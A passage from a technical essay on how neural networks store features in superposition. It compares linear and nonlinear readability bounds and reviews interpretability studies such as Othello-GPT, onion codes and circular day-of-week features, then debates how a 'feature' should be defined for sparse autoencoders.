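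The linear number is also problematic because the lower bound of Garg and colleagues for graded strengths requires ε to be greater than √5 k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 2.2 here. An error that large is meaningless when strengths lie between −1 and 1, since a probe that always returned zero would be off by at most 1. Garg and colleagues were mainly interested in much smaller k, around log m, which is only about 14 for a million features. Their bound for present-or-absent features requires only that k be less than √m, which is true here, but that bound also has an unspecified constant.

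A cruder version of the rank argument gives a definite number. Take ε = 0.5. Each diagonal entry of BᵀA must then be greater than 0.5, and the absolute values of the 100 largest other entries in a row must add up to less than 0.5. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry makes the diagonal 1 and leaves those 100 entries adding up to less than 1. Under that limit, the squares of a row's off-diagonal entries have the largest possible sum when all of the roughly one million entries are 1/100, and the sum is then 100. With the diagonal entry included, the squares in a row add up to at most 101. For any square matrix, the square of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is at most the rank times the sum of all the squared entries. The rank is therefore at least

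(10⁶)² / (101 × 10⁶) ≈ 9,900.

So a layer of 4,096 dimensions can't make a million features linearly readable to within 0.5 on every input with 100 active, however the network arranges them. Restricting strengths to positive values changes the result only slightly, to about 9,800. Linear and nonlinear reading therefore differ at this size, at least if the reading has to be accurate on every input.

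The random construction of Garg and colleagues has explicit constants and would use about 2.2 million dimensions here. This doesn't give a useful upper bound, because a million dimensions are already enough to give every feature its own axis. The minimum for linear reading is between 9,900 and a million dimensions, so 20,000 is possible but not a reliable estimate.

### When only typical inputs matter

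There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million, and a guarantee for every input must hold for all of them. Vompa seeks a weaker guarantee. He fixes a set of active features, draws all the directions at random, and asks how likely it is that any of the m readings is off by ε or more. He uses each feature's own direction as its probe vector.

Interference then mostly cancels. The inner products between random directions are as often negative as positive, so k terms of about 1/√d each add up to about √(k/d), whereas in the worst case they add up to k/√d. Vompa proves that the chance of misreading a given feature by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over all m features and requiring the total to be no more than δ gives, in the absence of noise,

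d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The dimension now grows with k instead of k². It would grow with k² again if the same random directions had to work for every active set, because δ would have to be small enough to account for all the possible sets. The logarithm of the number of sets is of order k log(m/k), and the formula multiplies this by another k.

For a million features with 100 active (m = 10⁶, k = 100), the formula gives 800 × ln(2 × 10⁸), or about 15,300 dimensions, when ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The table lists this with the other numbers for the same m and k.

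| Method | Inputs covered | Dimensions | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | All | 920 | Growth formula with the constant set to one |
| Linear | All | 20,000 | Growth formula with the constant set to one |
| Linear, error 0.5 | All | 9,900 | Fewer are impossible |
| Linear, error 0.5 | All | 1,000,000 | Always enough, with one axis per feature |
| Linear, error 0.5 | A fixed active set, with 99% probability | 15,300 | Enough if directions are random |

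The easier requirement has the larger number because 15,300 dimensions are certainly enough for it, while the 9,900 for all inputs is only a minimum and may be far less than what is needed. The difference in growth is clearer when more features are active. With 1,000 active, the same calculations give at least 500,000 dimensions for reading every input and 153,000 as sufficient for a fixed active set.

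The figure of 15,300 is also conservative, because it requires all million readings to be accurate at once. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees this for only 26 active features. Vompa gets a closer estimate by treating the interference as normally distributed. He compared this estimate with simulations of 2 to 24 active features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. The estimate approached the observed failure rate as failures became rare.

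For a layer of 4,096 dimensions with 100 active features out of a million, all at strength 1, the same approximation gives interference with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. With a threshold of 0.7, a linear reading would miss about 3 of the 100 active features and wrongly report about 4 of the 999,900 inactive ones. A TopK encoder with the true directions as its rows would get about 97 of its 100 latents right. A linear reading of this layer can therefore make very few errors on typical inputs, even though provably none can be accurate to within 0.5 on every input.

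This is an easy case because the active features are equally strong. If most of them were at strength 1, one at strength 0.3 would be only about two standard deviations above zero, and thousands of inactive features would have higher readings. Noise also increases the number of dimensions needed. The full version of Vompa's formula divides the permitted error between interference and noise, and giving half of it to noise raises the requirement from 15,300 dimensions to about 61,000. Real activation vectors probably contain some noise in this sense, since no dictionary reconstructs them perfectly.

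A network's directions stay fixed across inputs rather than being redrawn at random each time. If the directions are drawn at random once and the active sets vary independently of them, the 1 per cent failure rate becomes the expected share of inputs that fail. These failures would be concentrated in particular combinations of active features, which would fail every time they appeared.

### Features that are related

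The assumption most likely to be wrong for a trained network is that features' directions are independent of which features are active together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have inner products of about 0.016. If these two had an inner product of 0.5, "December" alone would add 0.5 to the reading for "Christmas", more than three times the standard deviation of the interference from 100 unrelated features. This would only make the reading too high in a sentence about Christmas in December, but it could make an encoder wrongly activate the "Christmas" feature in a sentence about an ordinary December day.

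An encoder can avoid this error with a row for "Christmas" that is orthogonal to the direction of "December", like the row for feature 1 when the plane held only two features. The row again has a length of about 1.15, which increases the interference from unrelated features by 15 per cent. If the inner product between the two directions were 0.95, the length would be 3.2 and the interference would more than triple. Correcting for related features therefore adds little interference when the overlap is moderate, but it adds a lot when two directions nearly coincide or when a feature has many close neighbours.

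Some evidence suggests that uneven overlaps matter for what models get right. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to use the angles between concepts' directions to predict which combinations of concepts a model would fail on. They first trained small models on SCAN, a benchmark of synthetic commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". They estimated a direction for each word by averaging activations over many commands that contain it, then ranked the commands by how much their words' directions overlapped. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the most overlap and rose almost steadily as the researchers included commands with less overlap.

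Larger language models showed a similar pattern when answering questions that require chaining two facts and when recalling facts in different languages. For these models, Lu and colleagues had to subtract the average activation of each cluster of similar prompts before measuring angles, because otherwise the angles mainly reflected features of the prompt, such as the type of task. Activations with such strong shared structure are very different from sums of independent random directions.

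The correlation doesn't prove that interference causes the failures. If a model has learned a concept badly, that alone might explain both the poorly separated direction and the unreliable behaviour. The angles also describe how the model writes concepts rather than how it reads them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that good probe vectors could separate concepts with very similar directions, so their explanation assumes that the model reads concepts less well than such probes could.

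### From the bounds to an actual model

These results take m and k as given, but nobody knows either value for a trained network, so the results don't show how many features a given model stores. An SAE has a number of latents and an L0, but the researcher chooses the number of latents and controls L0 through the sparsity penalty or by fixing the number of active latents. The results also assume that activation vectors are weighted sums of feature directions. They show which arrangements could exist, but not that training finds them.

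The bounds also don't cover what the rest of the network does with readable features. They may allow a layer to hold exponentially many features, but a network has to compute features as well as store them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit that computing features requires a much wider network than storing them. Storing m′ present-or-absent features takes only about log m′ dimensions if few are active at once. A network of fixed depth and numerical precision that can be set up to compute any list of m′ features of the form "a and b" needs a width of at least order √(m′ log m′). A network built for one particular list may need less.

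Garg and colleagues point out that if the next layer has d₂ neurons, it takes only d₂ linear readings. A layer with 16,384 neurons therefore can't read a million features individually, even if a suitable probe vector exists for each one. Either each neuron responds to a combination of features, or most features go unread at that layer.

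## Do neural networks read their own features only linearly?

The bounds on linear reading limit a network only if it reads each feature with a single inner product. Each neuron takes one inner product with its input, but earlier layers can already have changed that input. Several layers together may therefore be able to read features that a single component cannot.

### How a transformer reads the residual stream

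Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which works on each token separately. In most current models, both parts begin by normalising the activation vector. A common method, RMSNorm, rescales the vector to length √d. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* points out that this multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

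Normalisation is not quite linear, though, because that factor depends on everything in the vector. A neuron with weights w and bias β computes

w·x (√d/‖x‖) + β

before its nonlinearity. With a ReLU, it is active when w·x is greater than −β‖x‖/√d. If β is negative, this threshold rises with the length of x, so a weak feature can activate the neuron in a short vector but not in a long one.

The neurons in GPT-2 apply a smooth version of the ReLU to this linear reading. Many newer models, such as Llama, use gated neurons, which multiply one linear reading by a nonlinear function of another. A gated neuron can respond strongly only when two features are both present, but it still computes both readings as inner products.

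An attention head compares tokens i and j by multiplying a query and a key, each of which is a linear function of one activation vector:

(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ).

The attention score between vectors xᵢ and xⱼ is linear in either vector if the other stays fixed. When a token attends to itself, the two vectors are the same and the score is quadratic. The head turns its scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the value vectors W_V xⱼ. If the weights are fixed, this sum is linear in the vectors xⱼ. Each head in GPT-2 Small reads a 768-dimensional vector through 64 inner products each for the query, key and value.

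Apart from normalisation, every part of a transformer applies a linear map to the residual stream before any nonlinearity, so no part applies a deep function to it directly.

### What two layers can read

In the plane with three features, true strengths of 0.4, 1 and 0 gave the activation vector (−0.1, 0.87), and a single neuron returned zero for feature 1 instead of 0.4. Two MLP layers can recover the correct value if we ignore normalisation. The first layer computes |x₂| with two neurons, divides it by √3 and adds the result, 0.5, to the first coordinate of the residual stream. The vector becomes (0.4, 0.87), and a neuron with weights d₁ in the next MLP layer outputs 0.4.

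This is the exact formula for feature 1, spread over two layers. The drawback is that the correction lowers the reading for feature 2 from 0.8 to 0.55. A network with a spare dimension would do better to write the corrected value there.

A layer can also subtract interference, as matching pursuit does. If a neuron with weights d₂ writes −0.8d₂ to the residual stream, the next layer reads feature 1 at 0.3. Later layers could therefore recover feature 1 even when a single neuron gets zero.

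Training can produce mechanisms of this kind, at least in very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a pattern in its weights that removes interference. One neuron excites an output that should stay at zero, a second inhibits it more strongly, and the output's ReLU sets the negative total to zero.

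### Solving for a sparse code layer by layer

A deeper transformer can carry out many correction steps. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, proved this for a task in which the prompt lists some linear measurements of an unknown sparse vector. The transformer has to predict the result of a new measurement. In their construction, each layer improves an estimate b of the sparse vector:

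b ← S(b − MXᵀ(Xb − y)/(2n + 1)).

The rows of X are the n measurement vectors, y contains their results, and M is a matrix stored in the layer's weights. The function S shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. Attention computes the correction, and the MLP applies S, which it can build from ReLUs. This is a version of Gregor and LeCun's learned solver that adapts to the measurements in the prompt. Given enough measurements, there are weights for which, with high probability, the error bound shrinks by a constant factor with every layer.

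The proof uses attention with a ReLU in place of the usual softmax, and no normalisation. Liu and colleagues also trained two 12-layer transformers on random problems with 20 unknown entries, 3 of them nonzero, and 10 measurements. One matched the construction. The other, called "GPT-2" in the results, had an architecture based on GPT-2 but was not trained on language. Both predicted new measurements better than 12 steps of ISTA or FISTA. Liu and colleagues compared only prediction errors and did not check whether the trained networks compute the updates in the theorem.

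A more serious problem is that the theorem's task differs from reading features in superposition. The measurements come from separate tokens, and the construction gives every entry of the estimate its own coordinate, using vectors of 42 numbers for 20 unknowns. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions can't give each of a million feature strengths its own coordinate. Vompa cites the theorem as showing that language models are capable of nonlinear decoding, and concludes that they can store features too densely for a standard SAE to read. The theorem shows that transformers can run this type of algorithm, but not how one would run it on its own superposed features, or that any language model does.

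### Computing with features in superposition

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem closer to this one. The input features are present or absent and already in superposition, and a layer must compute "a and b" for every pair. One ReLU neuron can compute this for one pair, but using a separate neuron for every pair would require far too many neurons.

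The construction shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both a and b then gives "a and b". Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but rarely when few features are present, and the averaging keeps the error small. With m features, the number of neurons grows roughly as √m, although there are about m²/2 pairs.

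That growth rate leaves out powers of log m. Shi and colleagues calculate that in the simplest version of the construction, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore can't be used to estimate what a layer of realistic size can compute.

Small errors would also build up if many such layers followed one another. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting error-correction layers. The principle is rounding. If a feature is either present or absent, its reading r should be 1 or 0, and the function

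2 ReLU(r − ¼) − 2 ReLU(r − ¾)

returns 0 for any reading up to ¼ and 1 for any reading from ¾ upwards. By alternating layers that compute with layers that correct, a network can carry out long logical calculations on nearly all sparse inputs without letting interference grow. Rounding doesn't suit graded features, however, because it would turn a correct strength of 0.4 into 0.3. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have many features with more than two values.

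*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes how to remove the error completely between steps, again for features that are either present or absent. One technique sends each input feature to superposed "channels" reserved for the outputs that depend on it. The bound on how many features a layer can compute comes from the same paper.

These constructions are highly nonlinear as a whole, but each step depends on features being linearly accessible. Hänni and colleagues prove that for some pairs of features a and b, no MLP layer can make "a and b" separable by a threshold on a linear reading, even though a and b are each separable this way. The gap between inputs with and without such a feature can be arbitrarily small. If a and b can each be read linearly to within a small error, a pair of neurons can read them and pass them on in a form that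 makes "a and b" easy to compute. Keeping features linearly readable between layers is therefore useful in a network that computes over many layers, even when the layers themselves correct errors nonlinearly.

### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way. According to Shi and colleagues, these networks were two-layer MLPs that learned to compute pairwise combinations of sparse features.

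Shi and colleagues review another series of experiments, which had more mixed results. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task also contained a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when this mixture was removed.

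Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the mixture and changed the loss. The network handled half the features and dropped the rest when trained with squared error, but shared its neurons among all 100 features when the loss penalised large errors more heavily. In the version they examined most closely, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons. The training objective can therefore determine whether a network learns a mathematically possible form of superposition. Language models train on a different objective and a much broader task, so neither result applies to them directly.

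A linear probe can find a combination of features even if no later layer responds to it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random, untrained weights makes "a and b" linearly readable for every pair of features a and b, as long as few features are present at once. They suggest that this could explain why the researcher Samuel Marks found "exactly one of a and b" with linear probes in language models for arbitrary a and b.

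### The Othello case

A linear probe can also fail on a network whose features are linear. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. The same nonlinear probes had an error of about 26 per cent on a network with random weights, so their success depended on what Othello-GPT had learned. When the researchers used these probes to edit the activations, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. These results suggested that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly and used that representation.

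Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes had an error of less than 1 per cent in the later layers. Adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations also flipped a square and changed the predicted moves, about as reliably as the earlier nonlinear method.

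The relation between the two descriptions explains the failure of the first linear probes.

| Black to move? | Disc is "yours"? | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Black |
| Yes | Yes | White |
| No | Yes | Black |
| No | No | White |

A disc is black when exactly one of "black to move" and "yours" is true. A probe with a hidden layer can compute this combination from two separate axes, but a linear probe cannot. Othello-GPT can predict legal moves without computing it, because they depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

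A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the network does not represent the researcher's chosen variable linearly. It may still linearly represent a different variable from which the chosen one follows. The successful edits by Li and colleagues did not rule this out, since edits made with a nonlinear probe can indirectly change the right linear features. But researchers can't dismiss every nonlinear result this way, because with enough freedom to invent labels, they could find a linear description of almost anything. A new description needs evidence besides probe accuracy. Nanda and colleagues supported theirs with interventions, and their labels also fit the rules of the game.

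### Onion codes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues describe a nonlinearity that is harder to remove by relabelling. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens, which requires packing the whole sequence into one hidden vector. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 hidden units, distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction, with each position at its own scale, like the layers of an onion.

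A code with a single number shows why a linear probe fails. Let s₁ and s₂ be two tokens, each either +1 or −1, and store them as

x = s₁ + s₂/2.

If s₂ is +1, x is 1.5 or −0.5. If s₂ is −1, x is 0.5 or −1.5. The two cases alternate along the line, so no threshold on x can separate them. Instead, we can read s₁ from the sign of x, subtract it, and read s₂ from the sign of what is left. Matching pursuit uses the same procedure.

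In Garg and colleagues' terms, this simplified code has linear representation, because the number x is a weighted sum of the two tokens, but the tokens' directions are parallel, so it lacks linear accessibility. The code is a counterexample to the claim that a linear probe can always read the features a network stores.

Larger networks in the same study used separate linear subspaces for different positions, so the onion code seems to result from very limited space. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token and can attend to earlier ones, so packing a sequence this way is less useful. A network with an onion code also uses the second token only after producing the first, so if it has subtracted the first by then, the second is linearly readable when the network uses it.

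### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe features that need more than one direction. They found that the language models GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and changing the position on the circle changed the answers.

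Such a feature need not violate linear accessibility. If day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

two linear probes can read both of them exactly. The feature has two numbers instead of one, but each number is linearly readable.

Whether "it is Monday" counts as linearly readable depends on what kind of reading we allow. The inner product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other four days. If the correct values are 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day, the best single inner product still has an error of 0.47. But one neuron can remove the error with a bias and a ReLU:

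ReLU(r − 0.62)/0.38,

where r is the inner product. This gives 1 for Monday and 0 for the rest, up to rounding. A latent of a standard SAE can compute the same thing, so an SAE can represent the circle as seven separate latents. What it loses is the arrangement of the days, which the model needs for arithmetic.

The arithmetic itself is nonlinear. Moving around the circle by an angle that depends on another feature requires sums of products, as in

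cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The later layers can read the four coordinates linearly and then approximate the products. So nonlinear computation on a feature is not evidence that the network reads the feature nonlinearly.

### Evidence from large language models

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced such a computation in a large production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Attention heads transform this curve to compare the count with the line width. The model then combines an estimate of the remaining space with the length of the next word, representing the two in nearly perpendicular directions, so that a linear boundary separates words that fit from words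 that don't.

The layers together compute something that no single inner product could, but the final decision is linear. This is good evidence that language models transform features nonlinearly into a form that later layers can read linearly. It does not show that the models separate many superposed features that interfere with one another. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that curved and multidimensional features limit how far the picture of one direction per feature applies, but they don't show how common each kind is.

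Evidence about interference itself is weaker and comes from a small model. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, who made small changes to the activations of GPT-2 Small. They found plateaus around typical activation vectors, within which the output hardly changed. If the later layers responded linearly, the output would change in proportion to the disturbance. Layers that round off small errors should produce plateaus, but Hänni and colleagues call this only weak evidence of error correction. A softmax that already puts nearly all the probability on one token also responds little to small changes, so plateaus in the output could appear without any mechanism for removing interference.

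To settle the question for a language model, researchers would need to find a feature whose strength no linear probe can read accurately because of interference, and show that the model's behaviour still follows the feature's true strength. No published experiment appears to have demonstrated or ruled out such a case in a large language model.

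## Should a feature be defined by what later layers can access?

A network computes each layer from the layers before it, so any definition of a feature has to limit how an encoder may read an activation vector. Suppose layer 20 of a language model has a direction for sarcasm, which layers 6 to 20 computed from the vector at layer 5. An encoder that repeats those steps can read sarcasm at layer 5 too. An encoder reading one vector wouldn't have the information that attention brings in from other tokens, but without a limit it could compute everything that later layers derive from that vector alone. All of that would then count as features of layer 5, and we would learn almost nothing about the layer from a list of them.

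The LessWrong post *Some additional SAE thoughts*, by a researcher who had worked on an early SAE paper, argues, as Alain and Bengio did, that successive layers make information about the input easier to extract but don't add any. Only the nonlinear parts of a network can make a feature linearly readable if it wasn't already. A linear map T can't, because w·(Tx) = (Tᵀw)·x, so any feature that w reads after T can be read equally well before T using Tᵀw.

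Access can also improve gradually. The post cites evidence from Llama models, where the accuracy of probes for latitude and longitude rose fairly smoothly through the early layers. Its author also trained a small network to map pairs of inputs to outputs and measured the error after each layer. The error fell steadily even for individual pairs, and most answers became correct only near the last layer. The author doesn't consider this small experiment decisive. But if language models behave similarly, a feature may not appear at any single layer, and a definition based on access would need a threshold or a graded measure.

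### Three definitions

Garg and colleagues treat a feature as a function of the text that exists independently of any model, such as whether the text is about dogs. A definition then has to specify when a layer has that feature. Let z be the feature's value on an input and x the activation vector.

The strictest of the three candidates is linear accessibility, which requires a vector b such that

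|b·x − z| < ε

for every input in a stated set.

A more flexible definition uses the theory of usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues developed it in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They start from a family V of functions that a reader is able to compute. Each function f in the family takes x and returns a probability for every possible value of z. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average loss that any of them can reach,

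H_V(Z | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(z | x)],

and the usable information is

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X),

where H_V(Z) is the smallest loss without access to x. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

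The example of "exactly one of a and b" shows that usable information depends on the family of probes allowed. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and let x = (a, b). Then x carries one bit of information about whether exactly one is present. The best linear probe on x assigns a probability of one half to every input, so its usable information is zero. A probe with a hidden layer can get arbitrarily close to one bit. Once an MLP layer has written |a − b| to the residual stream, a linear probe can too. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never increase mutual information.

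For a suitable linear family, usable information equals the variance in z that the best linear reading explains. This is an average over inputs, whereas linear accessibility limits the error for every input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts only the information x adds to what another variable already provides. Researchers could use it to measure how much information a reader with a hidden layer gets beyond what a linear reading provides.

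To define features by access, we could let V contain either everything one layer of the network's type can compute or everything the remaining layers can compute together.

The third definition requires the network to use the feature. Let F be the later layers with their trained weights, and d the direction along which the network writes the feature. A layer has the feature if

E[D(F(x), F(x + δd))] > τ,

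where δ is a realistic change in the feature's strength, D measures the difference between two outputs and τ is a threshold. The output should also change in the way that the feature's description predicts. This definition needs a restriction too, because Sutter and colleagues found that unrestricted nonlinear maps pass causal tests even on models that can't do the task. Requiring a single direction d is one such restriction.

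### Three test cases

The inert gender neuron is the simplest case of information that is readable but never used. A single inner product recovers its value exactly, so it meets both access-based definitions of a feature, but it doesn't meet the causal definition because changing it has no effect on the output.

For information that a network uses only after several layers have decoded it, we can extend the onion code to ten tokens, each +1 or −1:

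x = s₁ + s₂/2 + s₃/4 + … + s₁₀/512.

A linear reading of x explains less than a thousandth of one per cent of the variance in the last token, s₁₀. One hidden layer needs at least 1,022 ReLU neurons to decode it, because s₁₀ flips between each of the 1,024 possible values of x and the next, and each neuron adds only one bend to the function. But nine layers can decode it with two neurons each, by finding the sign of what remains and subtracting it. If a later layer then uses s₁₀, the token meets the causal definition at the earlier layer, where it was not yet linearly readable. The size of the intervention matters, because a change large enough to flip s₁ would test a different token.

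In the third case, every neuron that uses a feature reads it with distortion. This can happen in the plane with three features. Suppose that every neuron using feature 1 reads it along d₁ and applies a ReLU, and that no later layer corrects the result. Suppose also that exactly two features are active on each input, with all pairs equally common and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best linear reading, with a constant added, then explains five sixths of the variance in feature 1, but the neurons output zero on a quarter of the inputs that contain it.

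The causal definition gives different results on different inputs. If features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, removing feature 1 changes a neuron's output from 0.5 to 0. If feature 1 is at 0.4 and feature 2 is at 1, removing feature 1 changes nothing, because the neuron outputs 0 either way.

| Case | One linear reading | One layer, any weights | All remaining layers, any weights | Causally used |
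|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert gender neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last token in the onion code | No | Only with at least 1,022 neurons | Yes, with nine layers | Yes |
| Feature 1 in the plane | Roughly on average, not on every input | Yes | Yes | On some inputs, at a distorted strength |

The plane also shows that whether something is a feature and what value it has are separate questions. To explain why the network mistakenly ignores feature 1 in the second case, a researcher has to know both that the vector contained 0.4 and that the neurons received zero, so a code with only one of these numbers is not enough.

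### What a component could use and what it does use

The two middle columns of the table allow the reader any weights, so they count too much as accessible. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues encountered the same problem with probes. In 2020 they had argued for using the most accurate probe available, but *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that receives the activations. The probe then measures how much that component could extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract.

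They applied this to attention heads and sentence structure. An attention head gives each pair of words a weight, so they scored a possible grammatical tree by multiplying the weights along its links, then dividing by the sum of these products over all possible trees. They then trained new query and key matrices to make the correct tree as probable as possible. By their estimate, an English sentence in their data contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. This probe extracted 28.0 bits from the best layer of BERT, and 25.5 from RoBERTa and 27.7 from ALBERT, two related models. It extracted far less from a network with random weights.

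An earlier type of probe, which in effect forces the query and key matrices to be equal, recovered only 23 bits. A probe more restricted than the real component therefore underestimates what the component could use. A single linear probe could likewise underestimate what the next step in the network can use if that step is a whole MLP layer.

The researchers then put the weights of BERT's attention heads into the same formula, and none of the heads produced anything closely resembling a syntax tree. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that several heads may each use part of the structure. Still, the experiment shows that a type of component can be capable of reading far more than the trained component demonstrably reads. If features were defined by what a component could read with any weights, nearly the whole tree would count as available to BERT's heads.

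Allowing all the remaining layers makes this worse near the start of a network. With dozens of layers still to come, the family includes almost anything the network might later compute, so it sets almost no limit. A family of one layer avoids this, but it excludes the last token of the onion code.

### The case for access, and a reply

*Some additional SAE thoughts* presents the best argument for linear access through a comparison with photographs. Two very different scenes can produce almost the same photograph, and it may take careful inference to work out which scene was photographed. But if two very different sets of features produced almost the same activation vector, the network would also have difficulty telling them apart. Training should therefore favour vectors that the network can easily read with its own operations, which are largely linear maps. An encoder that does careful inference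 is then solving a problem that training has already prevented.

The author adds that Aidan Ewart, another SAE researcher, tried an encoder with several layers and found it hard to match the standard encoder's performance, and that the features seemed less interpretable. O'Neill and colleagues later got the opposite result on GPT-2 Small, so this part of the case is weak. The author also accepts that the standard encoder gets feature strengths wrong when directions overlap, and wants to fix this while keeping the linear assumption "or a better prior if we can understand networks better". The author therefore treats linear reading as a guess about how networks work that evidence could overturn.

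In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues object to building that guess into the method. They argue that researchers should first establish how networks arrange their concepts, then choose methods whose assumptions match. They keep the claim that an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, but drop the requirement that all the directions be nearly orthogonal. They also suggest that features without linear access may make up part of the "dark matter" that SAEs fail to reconstruct.

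The results from their own encoder, MP-SAE, don't establish that such features matter, but the objection doesn't depend on those results. If features are linearly readable by definition, no experiment can discover one that isn't. The small recurrent networks with onion codes would then have no feature for a token that they store and later output correctly. It's better to define features another way and treat linear readability as a hypothesis about them.

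### Features of the activations and features of the model

The drawback of defining features by the structure observed in activations is that the network may not use that structure. The 2025 LessWrong post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of the vectors at a layer, and one way to find them is to look for the shortest description of those vectors. Features of the model are the ones its computations use. To find these, the post suggests looking for the decomposition that makes the network's causal graph as simple as possible, with few connections between features.

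One of their examples is a network that treats its two input numbers, x and y, as independent, although every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. A decomposition of the activations will find the curve, but nothing in the network depends on it. Real data contain a vast number of such regularities, and a model of limited size can learn to use only some of them.

Computation itself can also leave structure in the activations that later layers don't read. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The output weights read only one direction in the neurons' ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products. Nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others. In a larger version, an MLP layer with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions using ten neurons for each, so an average neuron takes part in 20 of them. An SAE trained on these activations could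 find many directions that seem related to some task and make partial sense, but miss the ones that the next layer reads.

Linear accessibility doesn't distinguish the important direction from the by-product directions in this example, since an inner product can read them all equally well. It is a property of the activations alone, although its defenders present it as the mark of a model's own features. We can determine whether a suitable b exists without looking at the later layers' weights. The information needed to identify the important direction is in those weights, or in gradients. A commenter on the post pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations is always a multiple of the important direction.

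In the researchers' third example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn the four combinations, because one active latent per input is sparser than two. A penalty that favours separate colours and shapes would fix this case, but the network might equally well use the combinations, and we can't tell from the activations which it uses. Separate latents can be sparser when several colours and several shapes are active at once, but even then the model might use the combinations.

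Other researchers replied in the comments that one could test whether a feature belongs to the model by changing it and observing the output. A defender of the post answered that such a test can't easily distinguish the true direction from a nearby one, and that researchers often don't know what output the change should produce. The Apollo researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

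### Defining features by their effects

Defining features by what they do to the model's output connects them to the model more directly. This works best for the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, where each dictionary direction corresponds to a nearly fixed change in the output scores. One of their features is active on the word "the" in materials science writing. It makes more sense as a change to the output that raises the probability of words such as "magnetic" and "coupling" than as a detector for what seems an odd category of input. The network makes this change where those words are likely to come next, which in the training data is often after "the" in a materials science paper.

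Looking at effects also removes some information that nothing later in the model can use. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore have no effect on anything later, yet an SAE trained on the neurons has to reconstruct them.

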